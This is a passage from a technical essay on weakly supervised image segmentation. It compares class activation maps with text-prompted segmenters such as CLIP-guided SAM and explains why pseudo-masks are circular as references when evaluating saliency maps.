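A small number of human masks can also give better results than image labels. In 2020, Choe and colleagues found that a simple network trained on a few annotated images per class located objects better than CAM on average. *CLIP-Guided SAM* (2026) uses CLIP to tell SAM which class to outline and fine-tunes the combination on annotated images. With 1/512 of the labels in COCO, probably about 200 photographs, it reached a mean IoU of 65.0%. Using image labels, *ModuSeg* reached 56.7% on COCO and *DiCLIP* reached 48.7%.

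These figures are not directly comparable, because *CLIP-Guided SAM* assumes that the classes in the photograph are already known. This assumption is harmless for making training masks, since the image labels provide that information. In the same study, a larger CLIP raised the score from 60.5% to 65.0%, while a larger SAM raised it only to 61.2%. Recognising the right region therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than drawing its outline.

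If a classifier's score map for "boat" peaks on the water and that point is used to prompt a segmenter, the result may be a sharp outline of the lake. The clean edge makes the mask look more trustworthy, but the label is still wrong. Using the text prompt "boat" instead avoids this dependence on the classifier's map.

Thresholding a CAM is therefore hard to justify as the main source of masks for ordinary photographs in 2026. A better plan is to prompt a segmenter with the class names, correct a few hundred masks by hand, and fine-tune on them if necessary. Score maps are still worth considering for unusual images on which pretrained segmenters fail. Sonar may be one such case. Baker and colleagues note that the available sonar datasets are small and use different sensors, which makes it hard to pretrain useful models.

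### When a pseudo-mask can replace a human one

Pseudo-masks are acceptable as training labels if the trained network is checked against human-drawn masks of other photographs. The check should report each class separately, because SEAM had a better average but a worse result for boats. It should also use photographs that were not used to choose the threshold. Chen and colleagues mention that other researchers choose their pseudo-labels by checking mean IoU on the training set, so a project with no human-drawn masks will probably get somewhat worse results than the published ones.

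Pseudo-masks are not acceptable as the reference in an evaluation of score maps. Suppose someone cuts the original duck map at 0.3 and saves the result, the head and three water cells, as the "ground truth". They then compare the original map with the one that gives water no weight:

| Map | IoU with the pseudo-mask | IoU with the true mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original, cut at 0.3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| No weight on water, cut at 0.2 | 1/5 | 2/3 |

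The original map gets a perfect score because it is compared with itself, and the better map loses points for leaving out the water. Refining the pseudo-mask or having a second network predict it makes the circularity harder to notice, but the reference may still include the water. Testing on new photographs doesn't help if their reference masks come from the same procedure.

Masks from a promptable segmenter avoid this circularity because they don't come from the map being tested. Agarwal and colleagues used masks from GroundedSAM, which combines SAM with a text-prompted detector, as ground truth when they sorted CLIP's errors into those caused by the object and those caused by the background. This is reasonable if the masks agree closely with human ones on a sample of the same kind of images. Even then, the segmenter could regularly get one class wrong despite high average agreement, and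 CLIP's errors on that class would be put in the wrong group.

A good pseudo-mask also doesn't prove what the classifier used. If a saliency map helped shape the mask, the mask may stop at the waterline even though the boat logit depends on the water. Yang and colleagues show that maps and predictions can be only loosely connected. They trained one classifier without guiding its maps, and others whose maps they pushed towards human masks, a segmentation network's predictions or random noise. All had a precision above 97%, but the maps pushed towards human masks fitted the objects much better than the unguided ones, and random noise ruined the maps.

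Their method uses global max pooling, which passes on only the highest activation in each channel, so many other activations can change without affecting any logit. With average pooling, the values in the raw map would at least have to add up to the logit, though those in a refined mask would not.
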